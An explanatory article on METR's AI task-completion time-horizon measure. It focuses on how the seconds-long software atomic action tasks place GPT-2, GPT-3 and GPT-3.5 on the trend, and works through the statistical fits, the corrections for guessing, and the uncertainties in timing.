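# Seconds-long tasks and the early part of the AI time-horizon trend

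## What is a time horizon, and why did its trend need tasks that take seconds?

In March 2025, researchers at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, proposed measuring AI progress by task-completion time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The paper plots this horizon for leading models against their release dates. It rises from two seconds for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, doubling about every seven months.

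Only three of the models, OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, date from before 2023. They fail almost every task that takes a person longer than a minute, so METR could place them on the plot only by writing a set of tasks that take seconds. The reliability of the early part of the trend therefore depends on those tasks.

### What the number means

Suppose an experienced bicycle mechanic needs five minutes to mend a puncture, forty minutes to fit and adjust new gears, and four hours to build a pair of wheels. A beginner tries many jobs of each length and gets nearly all of the five-minute jobs right, about half of the forty-minute jobs and almost none of the four-hour jobs. The beginner has a 50% time horizon of forty minutes. The horizon is measured in the mechanic's time, so it doesn't matter how long the beginner takes.

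According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they can do at all, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works alone for two hours.

A model can complete some tasks that are longer than its horizon. o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, completed several tasks that take people more than four hours. The horizon is therefore not the longest task a model can manage, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page by a research group that collects data on AI trends, describes it that way. Success rates also vary widely between tasks near the horizon. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on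 the rest.

An hour on this scale means an hour of work by a capable outsider, who may be much slower than someone who knows the project. METR's baseliners, the people it times, have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without prior context, as a new hire or a freelancer would. On a handful of issues in METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers.

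### From test results to a horizon

Apart from the short tasks, the original suite draws on two existing collections. HCAST supplies 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people from about a minute (looking up a fact on Wikipedia) to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplies seven open-ended machine-learning research problems, such as writing a fast routine for a graphics chip, and METR rates each at eight hours.

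For most tasks, METR sets the human time at the geometric mean of the completion times from successful baseline attempts. For n attempts, this is the nth root of the product of their times, so one very slow attempt distorts it less than it would an ordinary average. Researchers estimated the human time for 21 HCAST tasks that had no baseline.

Each model then tries each task about eight times. On the longer tasks it works inside a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and act in several steps. METR counts every attempt as a success or a failure, so it sets a pass mark for tasks that give partial scores. The pass mark on HCAST is the target score the baseliners were aiming for, and on RE-Bench it is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

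From these results Kwa and colleagues fit a success curve for each model:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, and p is the probability that the model completes it. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit finds two numbers for each model, the horizon h and the slope β. When t equals h, the difference of logs is zero, so p = σ(0) = 1/2. The slope β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

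In this invented example, a model has h = 60 minutes and β = 0.6, and logs are to base 2, so one unit is one doubling of task length. The model has a σ(1.2), or 77%, chance of succeeding at a 15-minute task, which is two doublings below the horizon, and a 23% chance at a four-hour task, which is two doublings above it. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times in five, is about 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. The slope is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

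HCAST and the short tasks are grouped into families of similar tasks, on which a model tends to do well or badly together. The fit gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n, so sixteen variants of one problem count as much as four unrelated problems. Each model is fitted separately, and the difficulty of every task is set in advance by how long it takes humans, so adding a new model doesn't change the older models' horizons.

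The formula makes a strong assumption by fixing difficulty in advance, with every tenfold increase in human time counting as the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed this assumption by fitting a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. In this fit, difficulty for the models hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rises close to linearly with the log of human time elsewhere. The scale is still usable, but equal distances on it are not always equal gains, since going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

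### From horizons to a doubling time

With a horizon for each model in hand, Kwa and colleagues fit a straight line by ordinary least squares:

log₂ h = a + b × (release date in days)

The slope b is the number of doublings per day, because h doubles each time log₂ h rises by one. The doubling time is therefore 1/b days. (With natural logs, it is ln 2 divided by the slope.) A straight line on a log scale is an exponential curve on an ordinary scale. An exponential curve fits these points well, but linear and hyperbolic curves don't fit well.

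The time horizon of frontier models released from 2019 to 2025 doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. It grew about 3.4-fold per year (95% interval 2.9-fold to 4.6-fold).

The endpoints give a rough check. The increase from two seconds to 110 minutes is a factor of 3,300, or nearly twelve doublings, in a little over six years, which works out to one doubling about every 190 days. The fitted doubling time is longer because the fit includes all the models, and o3 lies above the line.

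GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). That is about seven doublings above GPT-2's two seconds, so more than half of the twelve doublings happened in the years that only the three early models cover.

The interval of 166 to 240 days comes from a bootstrap, a way of estimating uncertainty by redrawing the data at random. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times, redrawing the task families, then the tasks within them, then the individual runs. When a draw happens to contain easy tasks, all the models' horizons tend to rise together, so the slope changes much less than any single horizon does. This is why they are more confident in the slope than in any one model's horizon. But they didn't redraw the set of models, so the interval doesn't account for how few there are. They varied the models only in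 a separate check on their forecasts.

### Why METR wrote shorter tasks

Before METR added tasks that take seconds, its researchers did exploratory work using only HCAST and RE-Bench. They measured nine frontier and near-frontier models released in 2023 and 2024. In the resulting trend, to which they later added o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon doubles about every six months.

The data were a weak basis for a trend. Only two of the models came from 2023, and both were versions of GPT-4. The release dates spanned two years, the horizons spanned about five doublings, and the error bars were very wide. When the researchers kept only the 2024 models, the doubling time dropped to about three months.

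Whether the time horizon doubles every six months or every three matters for a forecast. Kwa and colleagues use a month of work, 167 hours, as their landmark. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had a horizon of 39 minutes, which is eight doublings short of that. Eight doublings take four years at the six-month rate and two years at the three-month rate.

More data would help, and since nobody can test future models, it had to come from older ones. But HCAST and RE-Bench are useless for measuring models that old. GPT-3 scored zero on both, and GPT-3.5 averaged 1% on HCAST and zero on RE-Bench. GPT-2 can't take in enough text at a time to work in METR's scaffold, so METR simply entered zeros for it.

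When a model fails every task, the results can't determine its horizon, which need not be zero. Locating the point where the success curve crosses 50% requires some successes. With only failures, lowering the horizon h always improves the fit. A horizon of ten seconds and a horizon of a tenth of a second both fit a model that fails every hour-long task. The most anyone could say of GPT-3 is that its horizon was probably shorter than the shortest HCAST tasks, which take around a minute.

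According to Lee, METR needs easy tasks that a model can solve and harder ones that it cannot, to bracket the model's ability. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that nobody had built a test with questions easy enough to measure GPT-2's ability and hard enough to challenge Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

METR solved this by writing 66 single-step tasks, called software atomic actions (SWAA), such as picking out which of four files most likely holds a password. These brought the shortest human time in the suite down from about a minute to under two seconds. Early models could now get some tasks right while still failing many others, so their success curves could cross 50%. This extended the series from two years of release dates to six. The doubling time over the longer series was 207 days, compared with 172 days for 2023–2025 models without SWAA,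 a difference that Kwa and colleagues put within the margin of error.

The drawback of the extension is that the early trend depends entirely on SWAA. Without SWAA, the three points before 2023 would disappear from the plot rather than just become less certain.

### The upper end of the scale

By 2026 the same difficulty had appeared with the longest tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR calls this version Time Horizon 1.1, or TH1.1, and the original TH1. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models were close to solving all of it. METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, at about 12 hours, but Lee notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66.

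In May METR added an early version of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours". Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, relaying a report by the technology outlet The Decoder, gives an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours and attributes it to the small number of long tasks, since only 5 of the 228 take people 16 hours or longer. This is the opposite of the problem with GPT-3, because a model that fails at almost nothing gives the fit very little data to limit h from above. Since then METR has carried a notice on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the TH1.1 tasks, so 16 hours is best read as the upper limit of what that suite can measure reliably.

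METR again responded by changing the tasks. On 20 November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds far longer tasks than the original suite had, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities still grow exponentially on the new plot, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding. In one new task, models had to design evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful.

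## What are the software atomic actions, and how did early models score on them?

A software atomic action is a single step of the kind that programmers take all day, such as choosing which file to open or finishing a line of code. Kwa and colleagues observed that intellectual work consists partly of steps like these, which take well under a minute and which someone can time. The 66 SWAA tasks fall into five families. In three of them the answer is a choice from a list:

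- File selection: which file has a certain property, or is the right one to read in some situation?
- Alert triage: which team at a company should investigate an alert?
- Request routing: what action should follow from a request?

The other two ask for a short written answer:

- Code completion: supply one missing word of code.
- Maths: solve a simple arithmetic problem, which may be a bare sum or a word problem about software engineering.

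METR has published two examples, both about choosing a file. The first is "Which file is a shell script?" (a text file of commands for the computer to run), with the options run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md. Anyone who knows that shell scripts conventionally end in .sh can answer it, and its human time is three seconds. The second is "Which file is most likely to have a password in it?", with the options credentials.txt, installation_notes.txt, main.py and launcher_win.exe. The best answer is clearly credentials.txt, although programmers do sometimes leave passwords in files like main.py.

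These questions test knowledge that a professional programmer needs, but they don't require a model to plan or to act over several steps.

Easy tests for language models already existed, such as LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and GSM8K, which consists of school-level maths problems. Kwa and colleagues wanted actions that occur in software work and inside their own longer tasks, and they judged that the skills those tests measure don't apply directly to software engineering. The maths family fits this reasoning least well, because a bare arithmetic problem is no closer to software engineering than a GSM8K problem.

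### How METR wrote and filtered the tasks

The researchers wrote a preliminary set of 71 tasks before running any model on them. If they had tried each question on GPT-3 as they wrote it, they could have kept the ones that gave a neat result, perhaps without meaning to. Two well-known benchmarks, HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, were instead filtered against the best models of the day, which makes those models look weaker than they would on an unfiltered set.

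Writing the tasks without seeing the models' scores doesn't remove the task writers' general expectations. They concentrated on tasks of 2 to 15 seconds because they wanted to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3, and by then AI researchers had a fair idea of what such models could do. One researcher, Amy Deng, created most of the tasks, so the suite partly reflects her sense of what a typical small step looks like. Claude also wrote many of them, according to one of the paper's authors. Questions written by one language model may be unusually easy for another to answer, and hiding the scores doesn't prevent that.

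METR also developed its prompt, the text that introduces each question to a model, on a separate set of tasks. Wording can change a weak model's score a good deal, and adjusting the prompt while watching scores on the real test would have tailored it to those particular questions. A low score could still come partly from a prompt that suited the model badly.

In the last step, METR dropped every task that more than one baseliner failed, which reduced the suite from 71 tasks to 66. If several competent people get a three-second question wrong, the question is probably ambiguous or its official answer is wrong, and a model shouldn't lose marks for it. The filter used only human results, so it didn't directly favour any model. But with only three or four people attempting each task, a question that one person in four gets wrong could easily survive. The filter could also remove sound but hard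 questions, which would make the suite slightly easier for both people and models.

### Timing tasks that take two seconds

METR's usual timing setup adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds to each attempt, which is tolerable for an hour-long task but not for one that takes two seconds. Kwa and colleagues therefore used a custom web app for SWAA. METR employees with relevant expertise did these tasks, while outside contractors did the longer ones. The clock starts after the person has read the general instructions and stops when they answer, so it covers only reading the question and choosing a response.

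People could select only one option on multiple-choice tasks, so they couldn't click through the list until something worked. On written-answer tasks they could keep trying until they were right, so they failed only if they chose to skip. METR collected four attempts at each multiple-choice task and three at each written-answer task. Of the 249 attempts, 236 succeeded, or about 95%.

If all 249 attempts were on the final 66 tasks, the suite has 51 multiple-choice tasks (204 attempts) and 15 that need a written answer (45 attempts). If the count includes attempts on the five discarded tasks, the split is closer to even.

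As on the longer tasks, the human time for each task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. With so few attempts, a brief hesitation affects the result. If one of four people takes eight seconds instead of two, that task's human time rises by 41%. These errors should partly cancel over 66 tasks, unless they are all in the same direction.

### How METR ran the early models

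By 2025 METR could no longer test the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because OpenAI had withdrawn them. Kwa and colleagues used the closest models OpenAI still offered, davinci-002 for GPT-3 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct for GPT-3.5. They plotted these substitutes' scores at the release dates of the originals, 2020 and 2022. They could test GPT-2 itself because its weights are public.

OpenAI advertises the replacements as equivalent in performance, which is the justification for the swap, but METR had no way to check this against the originals. If a replacement is better than the original, its horizon is too long for its date on the plot, and if it is worse, too short. This uncertainty affects two of the three early points. The bootstrap doesn't include it, because resampling tasks and runs can't show how the original models would have done.

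On SWAA, METR gave each model a few-shot prompt, which shows some solved examples before the real question, instead of the agent scaffold it uses for longer tasks. The examples particularly help GPT-2 and GPT-3, which are base models that OpenAI trained to continue text and not to follow instructions, because they make an answer the natural continuation.

On the longer tasks, davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct worked in METR's standard scaffold, which requires a model to write each command in a fixed format. The GPT-3 model, davinci-002, struggled with this. In one run that Kwa and colleagues reproduce, it received a reminder to put each tool's name in angle brackets and replied with a list of commands in a different format. Its failures on HCAST therefore come partly from trouble with the tools, which SWAA does not require, as well as from the difficulty of the tasks.

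GPT-2 couldn't work in the scaffold, so METR entered zeros for it on HCAST and RE-Bench. Kwa and colleagues reasoned that GPT-2 would score zero because davinci-002, a far more capable model, scores zero on the same tasks. This is a safe guess rather than a measurement, and they report that leaving the zeros out makes a negligible difference to their results.

### The scores

The table shows the average success rates that Kwa and colleagues report for the three early models and the first version of GPT-4. A rate of 1.00 would mean success on every attempt.

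| Model | Model that METR ran | Date on the plot | SWAA | HCAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 | 2019 | 0.40 | not run, entered as 0 |
| GPT-3 | davinci-002 | 2020 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 2022 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 (0314) | 2023 | 0.98 | 0.23 |

GPT-2 did better than chance. Even if every SWAA task were multiple choice with four options, random guessing would average only about 0.25. Some of GPT-2's successes must still have been lucky, and METR's success curve doesn't correct for this. The simplification affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

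SWAA separates the three early models well. GPT-3 scored 25 percentage points above GPT-2, equivalent to about 16 of the 66 tasks, and GPT-3.5 scored 30 points above GPT-3, or about 20 tasks. The suite can measure almost no improvement beyond GPT-3.5. GPT-4 scored only three points higher, or about two tasks, which could easily come from the choice of questions.

HCAST can't distinguish GPT-3 from GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 scored 0.23 on it, and later models spread out above that. Each suite is therefore informative about one period, SWAA up to 2022 and HCAST from 2023. Neither suite measures GPT-3.5 well, because it passes nearly every SWAA task and fails nearly every HCAST task. Of the early models, only GPT-2 and GPT-3 have scores well away from both the top and the bottom of the scale, and only on SWAA.

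### Whether newer models still take the short tasks

METR's suite still includes the short SWAA tasks, but the 73 tasks added in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) all came from HCAST. METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 because that would have required significant changes to the scaffold. Their original SWAA scores still determine where they appear on the plot.

It is less clear how METR uses SWAA when it tests a new model. Kwa and colleagues give no SWAA score for o3 or o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model released at the same time, in their table of success rates, and they don't explain why. Yet in its later evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR wrote that agents attempt all 170 tasks in the original suite, which include SWAA. METR also described SWAA there as a source of information about models from before 2023, which fits the scores above.

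METR's description of its current procedure also suggests that it no longer runs new models on SWAA in the ordinary way and may be filling in their scores. METR says it launches six runs per task, for a total of about 1,000. Six runs on each of the 228 tasks in the TH1.1 suite would make 1,368, while six on each of the 162 non-SWAA tasks would make 972. And METR describes a run as an agent working through many steps, which doesn't fit a three-second question. But "about 1,000" is a loose figure, so the arithmetic isn't conclusive.

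A model that can do hours of programming will presumably get almost all of the short tasks right, so METR could assume a perfect score and seldom be far wrong. But the difference between 98% and 100% may still matter. METR warns in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that its success curve is very sensitive to how well models do on very easy tasks. A few failures on these tasks tend to make the curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

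Very short tasks could also become useful again for measuring the length of task that a model completes 99% of the time. METR says it would need many more tasks for this, and very short ones. It hasn't reported such a figure, partly because short tasks are harder to design and to time reliably, and because a few broken questions would distort the result much more at 99% than at 50%.

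## How does a score on these tasks become a horizon of seconds?

METR's fit turns GPT-2's score of 40% on the short tasks into a horizon of 2.4 seconds, GPT-3's 65% into 8.9 seconds and GPT-3.5's 95% into 36.3 seconds. These figures come from METR's original TH1 data, as reproduced in *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page on the trend. Each horizon is roughly four times the one before.

Some of these horizon estimates are more reliable than others. GPT-3's falls among tasks that actually take people about nine seconds. GPT-2's depends on how one treats lucky guesses, and GPT-3.5's falls at a length where the suite has almost no tasks.

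### Why a model with no successes has no horizon

Fitting a success curve means choosing the horizon h and the slope β that make a model's actual results as probable as possible. METR does this by maximising the log-likelihood, which is proportional to

Σ w [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)]

The sum runs over all the tasks. S is the share of attempts at a task that the model passed, p is the success rate the curve predicts for that task, and w is the family weight of 1/√n. Confident wrong predictions lower the sum the most. If the curve predicts 99% success on a task the model always fails, that task contributes w log 0.01, a large negative number.

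For a model that fails everything, S is zero throughout and only Σ w log(1 − p) remains. This sum rises towards zero as p shrinks, and lowering h always shrinks p. Suppose that a model tries ten one-hour tasks and fails them all, and fix the slope at 0.6 per doubling of task length. The probability of ten failures then depends on h as follows:

| Assumed horizon h | Probability of ten failures |
|---|---|
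| 1 minute | 75% |
| 10 seconds | 94% |
| 1 second | 99.2% |
| 0.1 seconds | 99.9% |

However small h is, a smaller value does slightly better.

Statisticians often handle runaway parameters by regularisation, which means subtracting a penalty for extreme values. A penalty on very small values of h would produce an answer here, but the penalty's strength would determine that answer. The penalty that METR used until March 2026 wouldn't have produced an answer, because it applied only to the slope. A flatter curve reduces that penalty, and lowering h further keeps the predicted success rate near zero.

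*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025) repeated METR's analysis using only the HCAST tasks that METR classed as fully private, which left out SWAA. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had no recorded success on any of those tasks. When they were included, the program printed many warnings and gave mid-2024 as the date when AI would be able to do month-long tasks, nearly a year before the analysis itself. For this reason, abstractapplic dropped the three models. Megan Kinniment of METR confirmed in a reply to the post that their horizons are undefined without SWAA.

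### GPT-2 and lucky guesses

With SWAA included, GPT-2 has both successes and failures, and a rough calculation shows how 40% becomes a couple of seconds. As a simplification, treat every SWAA task as taking five seconds and keep the slope at 0.6 per doubling. (The real tasks run from about one second to 30, and METR fits the slope to the data.) Solving the success curve for h gives

log₂ h = log₂ t + ln(p/(1 − p))/β

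For p = 0.4, ln(0.4/0.6) is −0.41, and dividing by 0.6 gives −0.68. GPT-2's horizon is therefore about two-thirds of a doubling below five seconds, or about 3.1 seconds. That is close to METR's 2.4 seconds for such a crude calculation.

But this counts lucky guesses as things GPT-2 could do. METR's curve falls all the way to zero as tasks get longer, while a curve that allows for guessing levels off:

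p = c + (1 − c)σ(β(log h − log t))

Here c is the chance of guessing correctly, which is 0.25 on a question with four options. The AI model either solves the question, with probability σ(·), or guesses. Kwa and colleagues point out that item response theory, the statistics of exam scores, has a standard statistical model that includes c, but they set it to zero.

Adding the floor also changes h from the task length at which a model passes half the tasks, which is METR's definition, to the length at which it can do half of them without guessing. With c = 0.25, the model passes 62.5% of tasks at t = h, because it also guesses correctly on a quarter of the rest. The two definitions give nearly the same horizon on long tasks, such as writing a working program, because guessing almost never succeeds on them.

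If every SWAA task had four options, GPT-2's 40% score would correspond to a true ability of (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 20%. Putting 0.2 into the same formula gives a horizon 2.3 doublings below five seconds, or about one second. In this simplified version, guessing triples GPT-2's horizon.

The real correction is probably smaller. Some SWAA tasks require a written answer, which a model is unlikely to get right by chance. If 51 of the 66 are multiple choice, as the number of human attempts suggests, then GPT-2 solved about 17 tasks and got another nine or ten right by chance. Its corrected horizon would be about 1.5 seconds. A curve with a floor would also tend to be steeper, because lucky answers on the harder questions would no longer flatten it, and a steeper slope keeps the horizon closer to five seconds. Also, c may not be exactly 0.25, because a base model like GPT-2 can answer with text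 that isn't one of the options or choose the first option too often.

A corrected horizon of one second would also be hard to check. The shortest SWAA tasks take people between one and two seconds, so the suite would have almost no tasks below GPT-2's horizon, and the value would come from extending the curve past the easiest questions. METR's figure of 2.4 seconds is already close to the length of the shortest tasks.

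The same correction lowers stronger models' scores less, because fewer of their correct answers are lucky guesses. GPT-3's score falls from 65% to 53%, which lowers its horizon in the simplified calculation from 10 seconds to 6. GPT-3.5's score falls only from 95% to 93%. Ignoring guesses therefore overstates the earliest model's ability the most, which makes growth between the models look slower than it was.

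Kwa and colleagues say that leaving out the correction doesn't meaningfully change their results, but they give no corrected horizons. Their claim is plausible for the trend as a whole, since a factor of three is 1.6 doublings and the trend covers nearly twelve. However, how far an error in the first point moves the doubling time also depends on that point's position at the end of the line. The correction matters more for GPT-2's own horizon, which is one second or three depending mostly on a modelling choice.

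Thomas Kwa also thought a rough estimate was enough here. He wrote in a comment on abstractapplic's post that GPT-2 and GPT-3 were unlikely to have horizons ten times different on another benchmark. This is an informed judgement, not a measurement, and it allows for errors as large as guessing could cause.

### The zeros that METR entered for GPT-2

METR entered 104 zeros for GPT-2 on HCAST and RE-Bench. Kwa and colleagues could remove these zeros with negligible effect, even though they outnumber GPT-2's 66 real results.

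In a logistic fit, each result pulls on the curve in proportion to the gap between the result and the prediction. With a horizon of 2.4 seconds and a slope of 0.6 per doubling, the curve predicts that GPT-2 passes 1.8% of four-minute tasks, 0.2% of one-hour tasks and 0.03% of eight-hour tasks. A failure on one of these tasks is almost exactly what the curve predicts, so adding it changes the fit very little. For a SWAA task, the curve predicts something like 40%, and a single attempt scores either 0 or 1, so each result pulls the curve strongly up or down.

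The zeros on HCAST can still affect the slope a little, because those tasks are so much longer than the SWAA tasks. If GPT-2's success rate fell only gently with task length within SWAA, a curve fitted to SWAA alone might predict a few successes on HCAST, and the zeros would make it steeper. But GPT-2 scores near 50% on tasks of a few seconds, so its horizon must be close to that length whatever the slope is. In the simplified calculation, halving the slope to 0.3 gives a horizon of 2.0 seconds and doubling it to 1.2 gives 4.0 seconds, so a fourfold change in slope changes the horizon only twofold.

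### GPT-3

GPT-3 is the early model whose horizon is easiest to estimate. Its horizon of 8.9 seconds is within the range of 2 to 15 seconds where METR concentrated the SWAA tasks, so many tasks are shorter and many are longer. GPT-3 passed about 43 of the 66 tasks, and the simplified calculation gives a horizon of 10 seconds.

GPT-3's zeros on HCAST are real results, but its malformed tool commands show that they partly reflect trouble with the scaffold. Its horizon would probably not be much longer if it had handled the tools well. With a horizon of 8.9 seconds and a slope of 0.6, the curve predicts success on only about 5% of four-minute tasks and 1% of half-hour tasks. Even if the scaffold prevented all of those successes, restoring them would mainly flatten the far end of the curve, and the short tasks would still keep the 50% crossing near nine seconds.

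GPT-3's point is therefore uncertain mainly because correcting for guessing might lower it by a third or more, and because METR had to test a replacement for the original model.

### GPT-3.5 and the gap between the suites

The longest SWAA tasks take about 30 seconds. The shortest HCAST tasks take about a minute, but Kwa and colleagues note that most take longer than four minutes. Very few tasks therefore fall between 30 seconds and four minutes, a range of about three doublings. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this gap limits their ability to measure horizons in that range, and GPT-3.5's horizon of 36.3 seconds falls there.

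GPT-3.5 failed about three SWAA tasks and passed about 1% of HCAST, and these few exceptions give its curve a slope and a definite crossing point. If it had passed every SWAA task and failed every HCAST task, a curve that dropped straight from 100% to zero would fit the results perfectly whether the drop came at 35 seconds or at 55, so the results would not determine the crossing point.

A second simplification shows how this works. Put all of GPT-3.5's SWAA results at five seconds, with a 95% success rate, and all of its HCAST results at 30 minutes, with 1%. The logistic curve becomes a straight line if one plots ln(p/(1 − p)) against the log of task length, so two points are enough to fix it:

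- At five seconds, ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94.
- At 30 minutes, ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.60.
- The two lengths are 8.5 doublings apart, so the line falls by 0.89 per doubling.
- It reaches zero, which means 50% success, after 2.94/0.89 = 3.3 doublings.

Starting from five seconds, 3.3 doublings lead to a horizon of about 50 seconds. No task in this simplified data takes anywhere near 50 seconds. The number comes entirely from drawing a line between results at five seconds and results at half an hour, and it moves when either end moves:

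| Change to the simplified data | Horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 50 seconds |
| HCAST results placed at 10 minutes | 32 seconds |
| HCAST results placed at 2 hours | 86 seconds |
| 2% success on HCAST instead of 1% | 63 seconds |
| One more SWAA task failed | 43 seconds |
| One fewer SWAA task failed | 59 seconds |

A single three-second question can therefore shift GPT-3.5's horizon by around 15%. Scaffold problems matter more for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-3. If awkward tools made GPT-3.5 fail half of the HCAST tasks it could otherwise have completed, its true success rate there would be 2% and its horizon would be a quarter longer.

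Leaving out either suite makes the horizon estimate much worse. With the slope back at 0.6, a score of 95% at five seconds would put the horizon at two and a half minutes, while a score of 1% at 30 minutes would put it at nine seconds. The two estimates differ by a factor of 17. The fit can reconcile them only by using both suites and letting the slope adjust, which assumes that one smooth curve describes both kinds of task.

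The horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. In 2026 METR compared the logistic curve with several alternatives, including the Cauchy curve, which approaches 0 and 100% much more slowly, and the Weibull survival curve, which treats failing a task like a death in a study of how long patients live. For Claude Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5, and the horizons of most other models varied less. METR's published comparison starts with GPT-4, so it doesn't cover the three early models.

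The alternatives disagree far more when applied to the two simplified points for GPT-3.5. A Cauchy curve through both points crosses 50% at 13 seconds, and a Weibull curve crosses at about 150 seconds. Neither figure is a serious estimate, because a real fit also has to match the tasks in between. The Cauchy curve implies that GPT-3.5 would fail most SWAA tasks longer than 13 seconds, and the Weibull curve implies that it would pass over a third of four-minute tasks, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 1% on HCAST. The full data rule out such extremes but can't determine the curve within the gap, where little evidence contradicts a horizon of 30 seconds or of a minute.

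The published figure of 36.3 seconds is therefore an interpolation, and its decimal place means little. METR's bootstrap captures part of the uncertainty, since each resample of the tasks includes a different mix of the few questions GPT-3.5 gets wrong. But it fits the same logistic shape every time, so it doesn't measure how much the estimate depends on that shape.

The estimate for GPT-4, on the other side of the gap, has also changed. METR first estimated the March 2023 version's horizon at 5.4 minutes, then at 3.5 minutes with the revised task suite of January 2026, a fall of 35%. The estimate for the November 2023 version fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes such changes mainly to the different tasks and to random variation between runs. GPT-3.5 has not been remeasured with the revised suite.

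## Do seconds and hours measure the same thing on this scale?

Drawing one curve through GPT-3.5's results on five-second and half-hour tasks makes sense only if human time measures the same thing at both lengths. METR used different methods for the two kinds of task, both to time people and to test the models.

| | Short tasks (SWAA) | Long tasks (HCAST and RE-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| People timed | METR employees | Outside contractors |
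| What the clock covers | Reading the question and answering | The whole attempt, including general instructions |
| Human attempts that succeeded | 95% | 51% |
| How the model works | One prompt with solved examples | A scaffold for running commands |
| What success takes | One recalled fact, choice or sum | Many steps in the right order |

### How the timing differs

Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts at the longer tasks. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, the contractors spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A task that METR rates at 10 minutes may therefore involve only 2.5 to 7.5 minutes of actual work. At the lower figure, the rating is two doublings above the actual work time. SWAA times don't include this overhead, and it hardly matters on an eight-hour task, so it mostly inflates the ratings of the shorter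 HCAST tasks.

Counting the time people spend reading instructions and submitting answers is partly justified, because a model working in the scaffold also has to read the instructions and submit correctly. But a person can take minutes to read a page of instructions that a language model reads in almost no time, so reading time is a poor guide to how hard the task is for the model.

The effect of using employees for one suite and contractors for the other is harder to judge. The 5- to 18-fold gap between contractors and METR's own staff doesn't carry over to SWAA. The staff already knew the code they were fixing, and a SWAA task such as picking out a shell script from four file names doesn't require that kind of knowledge.

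The contractors also earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. According to Kwa and colleagues, this encouraged them to guess quickly or give up and move on to a task that suited them better. Of 558 attempts on the longer tasks, 272 failed. METR calculates the human time from successful attempts only, and people who would have needed much longer were more likely to give up, so the longest tasks look shorter than they are. SWAA has too few failures for this to matter.

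Random error may push the longest tasks in the opposite direction. In its 2026 study of modelling assumptions, METR estimated that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. With errors this large, the tasks with the highest ratings are disproportionately ones whose ratings are too high. METR treated the SWAA times as free of error because it had timed those tasks differently and they made essentially no difference to the results it was studying. That was reasonable for recent models, but it leaves the size of the timing errors on SWAA unknown.

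### The drop in success between the suites

Kwa and colleagues report that their success curves fit fairly well, except for a jump in success rates between the SWAA tasks and the HCAST tasks. Models should fail more often on longer tasks, but here the success rate changes too abruptly for a smooth curve to fit.

The reading overhead can't explain the fall in success between SWAA and the shorter HCAST tasks. If METR subtracted it, those HCAST tasks would move closer to SWAA on the time scale, and the same fall would happen over a narrower range of task times. The overhead is more likely to make the fall look less steep than it is.

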